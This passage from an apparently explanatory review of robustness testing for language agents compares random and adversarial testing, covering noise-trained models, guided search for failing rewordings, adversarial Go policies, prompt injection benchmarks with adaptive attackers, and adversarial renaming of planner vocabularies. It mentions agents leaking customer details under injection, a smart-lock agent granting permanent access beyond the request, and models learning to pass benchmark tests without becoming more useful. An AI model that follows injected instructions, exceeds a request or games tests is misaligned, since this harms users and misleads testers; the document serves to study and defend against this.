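The researchers trained a small Qwen2.5 model on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and compared it with the same model trained without noise. Each figure averages three training runs.

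| Change to the trained model | Trained without noise | SPrPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 60.0% |
| Random noise, as in training | 18.7% | 30.1% |
| 5% of units switched off at random | 12.2% | 20.9% |
| 20% of units removed | 2.3% | 12.4% |
| Weights rounded to 6 bits | 45.2% | 55.7% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 9.6% | 8.2% |

Success improved for several changes that weren't in training, with no loss on the unaltered model. But the results depend heavily on the noise level. Halving the noise gave no improvement under noise, and increasing it by 50% lowered the unaltered model's success to 48%. If the researchers picked the level using these same results, the reported gains are somewhat too high.

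The gains are also weak evidence that an agent can handle altered tasks. An airline could use this method to run its agent on cheaper hardware with rounded weights, but the agent might still fail when somebody renames a tool.

### General robustness or familiar changes

An agent trained on altered tasks may have learned to read its instructions and tools more carefully, or only to handle the particular changes it practiced on. It could succeed on new tasks with the same changes in either case, so the tester has to leave a whole kind of change out of training and then test the agent on it.

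This comparison requires three agents that start from the same model and get the same amount of training on the same number of tasks. Agent A trains on the original tasks, Agent B on altered tasks that exclude one kind of change, such as merged tools, and Agent C on altered tasks that include it. All three then attempt new tasks with that change.

general gain = B's success − A's success

gain from familiarity = C's success − B's success

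B should do nearly as well as C if training on altered tasks gives general robustness, but no better than A if it teaches the agent to handle only the test's own operators.

Zhou and colleagues ran nearly this comparison, with misleading tool information as the change left out of training. On tests with misleading information, the model trained on original tasks succeeded 18.8% of the time, the model trained on other changes 23.0%, and the model also trained on misleading information 30.3%. The general gain was 4.2 points, and the gain from familiarity was 7.3. The last two models had training sets of equal size, but the first model's was different, so the 4.2-point gain is less certain.

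Some of the 7.3 points may reflect the benchmark's own conventions. In one test, the model is asked "What is the capital of Brazil?" and calls a tool named "country_info.capital". The benchmark marks this wrong because the change added a tool named "cou_info.cap" and made it the expected answer. The user hadn't asked for a particular tool, and the original tool would presumably have given the same capital. A model can learn to pass such tests without becoming more useful.

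Liu and colleagues found that improvements generalized even less. They used supervised fine-tuning to train a model on seven changes to tool schemas, then tested it on other changes.

| Changes in the test | Gain over the untrained model |
|---|---|
| The seven from training | +14.6 points |
| A stronger version of one of them | +11.2 points |
| New combinations of them | +8.8 points |
| New ways of organizing tools into classes | +1.2 points |
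| New operators | −2.4 points |

They also tested the model from the mixed reinforcement learning on existing benchmarks. It gained 3.0 points on average with the altered schemas it had trained on and 0.3 points with the others. With the original tools, it lost one, three and ten points on three of these benchmarks. It gained on two sets of customer service tasks, but the same trained model also played the customer in those tasks.

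These results mostly support a slightly broader version of the second explanation. The agents learned the operators well enough to handle stronger versions and new combinations of them, but not new kinds of operator. The evidence comes from small models, and a larger one might generalize better. A stricter test would train an agent on one team's changes and test it on another's, because changes from one team often share templates and scoring rules. For example, an agent trained on AgentRobustBench's typos, duplicate tools and misleading names could be tested on merged tools and transactions.

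## Comparing the results with adversarial testing

Suppose an airline trains its booking agent on altered requests until the agent handles 99.9% of new paraphrases correctly. Few customers will use the other 0.1%. But if one of those paraphrases makes the agent waive a fee, a single customer can find it and post it online for others to use. Adversarial testing addresses this risk by searching the permitted changes for the ones that do the most harm. The table compares it with random testing and with a middle case that searches for failures using only harmless changes.

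| | Random testing | Guided search among harmless changes | Adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the change | A rule fixed in advance | A program that looks for failures | An attacker, or a program that plays one |
| What may change | Anything that leaves the right outcome the same | The same | Anything the attacker could reach |
| Does feedback guide the choice? | No | Yes | Usually |
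| Typical result | Average loss | Share of tasks with at least one failure | Worst loss found, or share of attacks that succeed |

The VDL study of rewritten code and the study of natural code changes belong in the first column, since their changes weren't selected for how much they hurt the agent. STARLA's search over a controller's episodes is closer to the second. A gap between two published figures can come from a difference in any row of the table, so it doesn't necessarily mean that one agent is more robust. The word "robustness" is also ambiguous, because Zhang and colleagues' formal definition for language models takes the maximum loss over all permitted changes, while most of the tests in the earlier sections report an average.

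### Average and worst-case harm

Let D(δ) be the loss that a change δ causes, p(δ) the share of tests that use it, and M the largest loss that any change in the set causes. Every D(δ) is at most M, and the shares add up to 1, so

average loss = sum of p(δ) · D(δ) ≤ sum of p(δ) · M = M.

The average equals the worst case only if every change the tester might draw is as harmful as the worst one. This is true however often the tester draws each change. It is also true if the adversary can use additional changes, because adding changes cannot lower the maximum.

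If the airline's agent always fails on 0.1% of paraphrases and succeeds on the rest, its average loss is 0.1 points and its worst-case loss is 100 points. Training on random changes rewards the agent for its average performance, so it may not fix these failures.

The inequality is guaranteed only when both results cover the same set of changes. Suppose one tester renames an agent's tools at random and measures an average loss of 12 points, while another searches for the most harmful synonym in the request and finds a loss of 5 points. The average exceeds the "worst case" because the second tester was not allowed to change the tools. This does not show that the search failed or that the agent resists attack.

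The inequality is also about the true maximum, which a search may not find. If a search finds a loss of 20 points and fresh runs confirm it, the worst case is at least that bad. But a search may find nothing only because it was done poorly.

### How random tests miss rare failures

If a share q of all variants makes the agent fail, n random draws contain no failure with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failure in 300 draws can find the largest rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, by solving

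(1 − q)³⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which gives q = 0.99%. A perfect result on 300 variants therefore leaves a failure rate of up to about 1% possible. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3/n.

Somebody who tries 1,000 variants will find a failure of rate 0.1% with probability

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%.

| True failure rate | Chance of a failure in 300 tries | Chance of a failure in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
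| 1% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 10% |

At a failure rate of 0.1%, the tester will probably see no failure and the attacker will probably find one, even though both draw at random from the same variants. The attacker also has less work per variant, because only the tester has to check that each one preserves the meaning of the request.

Attackers need even fewer tries when they can use feedback. If past results help them pick variants that make the agent fail 2% of the time instead of 0.1%, 50 tries give about the same chance of at least one failure (63–64%) as 1,000 random ones.

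This arithmetic assumes that particular variants reliably cause failures. If the agent instead fails 0.1% of the time on any wording, reusing a wording that came before a failure will cause another failure only 0.1% of the time.

### Random and worst-case noise in many dimensions

A precise theory relates random changes to worst-case changes for image classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) examines how much noise it takes to change the label of a picture of d numbers.

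Take a classifier that computes w · x + b for a picture x and chooses the label by whether the result is positive or negative. The pictures where the result is zero form a flat boundary, and the shortest way to reach it is to move straight along w. Call that distance r. A step in another direction, at an angle θ to w, has to be longer:

distance in that direction = r / |cos θ|.

When the number of dimensions d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to w, and |cos θ| is typically about 1/√d. Random noise therefore has to be about √d times as large as worst-case noise to change the label. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528, so √d is about 388. A classifier can tolerate a lot of random noise in such a picture even if a tiny, well-chosen change would alter the label.

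Fawzi and colleagues proved that the same relation holds for other classifiers if the boundary is close enough to flat near the picture. They also analyzed a middle case, in which the adversary chooses the worst change among combinations of m random directions. The distance is then about √(d/m) · r, or 10r when m is 1% of d. For the color picture, this restricted search reduces the necessary change from 388 times the minimum to ten times.

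Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connect the two kinds of robustness in the other direction. Suppose that adding normally distributed noise, with standard deviation σ for each number in the picture, makes the classifier wrong with probability μ, where μ is below one half. If the boundary is flat, its distance from the original picture is

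−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. An error rate of 1% puts the boundary 2.33σ away, although the noise itself typically has a length of about 388σ. Reducing the error rate to one in a million moves the boundary only to 4.75σ.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about normal distributions, implies that at least half of the noisy pictures lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. Ford and colleagues found that the distances in real image classifiers were close to those predicted for a flat boundary. A measurable error rate under random noise is therefore evidence that small adversarial changes exist too.

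It is tempting to apply this to language agents, but several of the assumptions don't hold:

- A picture can change by a small amount in any direction, whereas a request changes a word or a character at a time.
- The theory measures a change by its length, which is a poor guide to how much a rewording affects the meaning.
- Its random noise has no preferred direction, unlike paraphrases from a language model or a fixed list of edits.
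- The classifier gives one fixed answer, whereas an agent acts over many steps, partly at random, and may recover from an early mistake.
- Nobody has shown that the line between an agent's successes and failures is close to flat, or defined what d would be for a request.

So a booking agent has no equivalent of the factor 388. The theory does show that good average results can easily occur alongside a very bad worst case, and that a little freedom to search can matter a great deal. A tester has to measure whether either is true of a particular agent.

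### Searching for tasks that confuse an agent

*INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025; later renamed *TAI3*) searches for harmless rewordings that make tool-using agents fail. It uses 80 tool interfaces with 233 parameters, in finance, healthcare, smart homes, logistics and office work. For each parameter, a language model lists the kinds of value a user might give, grouped as valid, invalid or missing, and writes a simple task for each kind. The agent should carry out valid requests, reject invalid ones and ask for missing information.

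The search then rewords each task. One model proposes variants and checks that each keeps the user's intent. A smaller model scores the variants by how easily it can reconstruct that intent, and the search tests the agent on the worst-scoring variants first. The software also records which kinds of rewording caused failures before and tries them on similar parameters. In one failure, a user asked a smart-lock agent to let a guest in every week. The lock didn't support weekly access, so the agent granted permanent access.

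The main measure is the share of these groups in which the search finds at least one error within five tries. The baseline also rewords the task and reflects on earlier attempts, but has no scoring model or memory. Feng and colleagues' method did better than the baseline in all 45 tested combinations of agent, domain and type of request, by 0.7 to 19.5 percentage points and about 6 on average.

That baseline already uses feedback, so comparing against it doesn't show the gain over random selection. To measure that gain, the researchers generated 15 variants of each task and compared the five worst-scoring variants with five picked at random. The worst-scoring variants exposed more errors at every budget tested, but the paper reports this result only in a graph, without the numbers.

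These percentages are much higher than the agents' ordinary failure rates. If an agent makes a mistake on 15% of tries whatever the wording, five tries will produce at least one mistake 56% of the time. At an 18% failure rate, this rises to 63%. On valid requests, the baseline found errors in 55.6% of groups and the full method in 63.5%. A small rise in the failure rate per try could therefore explain the difference, although some groups were probably much harder than others.

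The scoring model can also favor bad tests. It ranks a variant as promising if the intent is hard to recover, which can also happen because the variant's meaning has changed. One successful strategy replaces a clear choice of travel class with vague words that imply more comfort. An agent that asks which class the customer wants is behaving sensibly, even if the test expects a booking.

The problem gets worse as real failures become rarer. Suppose that 2% of paraphrases accidentally change which booking is correct, and that the agent fails on 0.5% of the others. Among 1,000 random paraphrases, the tester will see about 20 false failures and about five real ones. A search that treats all 25 as successes will learn to produce more false failures. A guided search therefore needs stricter checks than random sampling, and a person should review the failures it finds before anyone counts them.

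### Tree search over prompt settings

Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, tested language models that drive a simulated car on a highway. The model reads a description of the nearby traffic and chooses whether to change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on. The tester can hide any of four sensor readings, add noise, reorder the details, remove the worked examples and switch between a cautious and an aggressive driving style. At least one sensor has to remain, so there are

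(2⁴ − 1) × 2⁴ = 240 settings.

The search builds a tree in which each branch adds one change. At each new setting, the model answers five times, and the search earns a reward if the answers become more varied or, in another version, if the chosen actions are worse. It then explores the promising branches more. The approach comes from testing aircraft collision-avoidance systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes it as a search for the most likely path to a failure, which is a useful compromise between the average and the worst case. The driving study doesn't weight its changes by likelihood, so a setting with three missing sensors counts as much as a setting with one.

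The published counts allow a rough comparison between guided search and random choice. When the search covered nearly all the settings, the models gave at least three different actions across five answers in about 45% of settings. When it could visit only about 60 settings, searches that looked for varied answers found this in 43–47% of the settings they visited. A random draw of 60 settings would be expected to give about the same share, so the guidance seems to have gained little or nothing at this size, although Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the smaller search is efficient. A larger search has more results to learn from and might do better.

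Varied answers aren't necessarily failures either, since slowing down and changing lanes may both be safe. Many of the 240 settings also change something that can reasonably affect the answer. A driver who can't see the other cars' speeds has good reason to act differently, and one who has been told to drive fast should do so.

### Strong on average, beaten by a trained opponent

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, is the best-known case of a system that is excellent on average but has a weakness that ordinary play almost never exposes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at a superhuman setting.

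The trained opponents won by leading KataGo into positions where it made serious blunders. They weren't better at Go than KataGo, and human amateurs could beat them. In the most effective line of play, KataGo's stones form a ring, and KataGo doesn't detect in time that the opponent is about to capture the whole group. Human experts learned to use this strategy without a computer's help, and it also worked against other leading Go programs.

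Finding the weakness took a great deal of access to KataGo, whose network the opponents could query during training to predict its moves. Using such a weakness takes much less access once someone has found it.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defenses: training on positions of this kind, repeated rounds of training against new opponents, and a different type of network. Some of the defenses stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all of them, mostly with variations on the same ring. Testing against new opponents is the adversarial version of testing on a held-out kind of change, since a defense that stops a known opponent may work only against that opponent's methods.

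Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so none of these losses can be the result of an oracle error. The opponent also chooses every other move, which is far more control than most people have over a booking agent. The results show that high average performance doesn't guarantee a tolerable worst case, but not how often language agents have comparable weaknesses.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, text that an agent reads while it works, such as an email or a web page, contains instructions from somebody other than the user. The agent should finish the user's task as if those instructions weren't there. This metamorphic relation also applies when a tester adds a harmless paragraph about pets to the fare rules, but whoever writes a prompt injection wants the agent to break it.

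Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) built *AgentDojo*, a widely used benchmark for this problem. It has 97 tasks, such as handling email, online banking and travel bookings, and 629 security tests. It measures how often the agent completes its task without an attack, how often it does so under attack, and how often it carries out the attacker's goal. The last two need separate measures because an agent can complete a booking and also send the customer's details to a stranger. An agent can also resist the attack but fail the customer's task, for example by stopping work whenever it reads something suspicious.

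Testing an agent with a fixed set of attacks can make it look safer than it is. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li ran 21 scenarios in which an attacking model saw the agent's replies and could change its approach over 15 rounds. The agent had no memory of earlier rounds. Only 0–1% of attacks succeeded in the first round, but 8.3–19.0% succeeded within 15 rounds, depending on the model under attack.

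The increase combines the effect of adapting with that of simply trying more often. Fifteen independent attempts that each succeed 1% of the time would succeed at least once in

1 − 0.99¹⁵ = 14%

of cases, which is in the middle of the reported range. If the rate in the first round is closer to zero, repetition explains much less. Fifteen first attempts without any feedback would be the right comparison.

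The averages also don't show how much the results vary by scenario. Overall, 8.3% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4, but in one scenario the rates were 60% and 7%, respectively. The number of published transcripts implies 15 attacks per scenario on each model, which would mean that nine of the 26 successful attacks on Opus came from this scenario. An airline with an agent like the one in that scenario would learn little from the overall rate.

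Results from an adaptive search also don't show how common failures are in ordinary use. *CART* (2026), which compares adaptive search with replaying fixed test cases, makes this point about its own figures: the share of tests in a risk category reflects where the search concentrated.

### Both kinds of test on the same agents

A low average loss would be more reassuring if agents that did well on random changes also did well against an adversarial search. Checking this requires running both tests on the same agents. In the closest study, *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) gave language models the rules of a small world and asked for a plan, for example to pick up a key and unlock a door. They then renamed the actions, objects and properties without changing the rules, and used a conventional solver to confirm that every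 renamed task still had a solution.

The new names came from three sources: a random choice of English words, a small language model instructed to invent deceptive names, and the same model after it was trained with reinforcement learning to produce names that made another model's plans fail. Obadinma and Zhu tested each source on 250 tasks, using four planning methods. The table gives DeepSeek-R1's success rate, averaged over the four methods.

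| Task | Original names | Random words | Untrained model's names | Trained model's names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | 91% | 83% | 77% | 24% |
| Go to an object | 98% | 94% | 82% | 54% |
| Stack blocks | 79% | 49% | 55% | 39% |

Random renaming can mislead testers about where an agent is weakest. It lowered the score by eight points on the door task and 30 on the blocks task, so a tester would conclude that the door task was fairly safe. But names from the trained model lowered the door task score by 67 points, the largest drop of any task.

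Which model loses more also depends on the test. Averaged over all tasks and methods, DeepSeek-R1 loses 14 points and OpenAI's o4-mini loses 20 with random words, but they lose 50 and 46 with the trained names. The comparison on trained names slightly favors o4-mini because the names were trained against a close relative of DeepSeek-R1.

ReAct is the only one of the four methods that is a full agent, alternating between acting and observing. With ReAct, DeepSeek-R1 unlocked the door in 99% of tasks with the original names, 92% with random words and 53% with names from the trained attacker. A simpler version of the attacker's training lowered success only to 85%. Someone who used only the simpler version would have concluded that random and adversarial renaming were about equally harmful.

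The study still doesn't measure an average and a worst case over the same range of possible names. The random names were all English words, while the trained model could invent any string without spaces. The untrained model had the same freedom, but its names did far less harm on the door task, so most of that gap comes from the training rather than the wider choice. The figures for the trained names are also averages over about 50 sets of names, and the worst set must have done at least as much damage. The tests used small puzzles and models from 2025. In a separate trial, DeepSeek-R1 worked out what most of the trained names meant when asked, then planned well using its own translations, so an agent that translated first might lose much less performance.

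None of the studies discussed here reports both the average loss and the worst loss over one fixed set of harmless changes for the same tool-using agents, so it is unknown whether the agents that lose least to random paraphrases, new tool formats or rewritten code would also lose least in a search for the worst change. A short list of changes would be enough to find out. With 240 checked variants of each request, a tester could run them all, calculate the average loss, and rerun the worst few to confirm the maximum. The tester could also use these results to compare how many tries guided and random searches need to find the worst variant.
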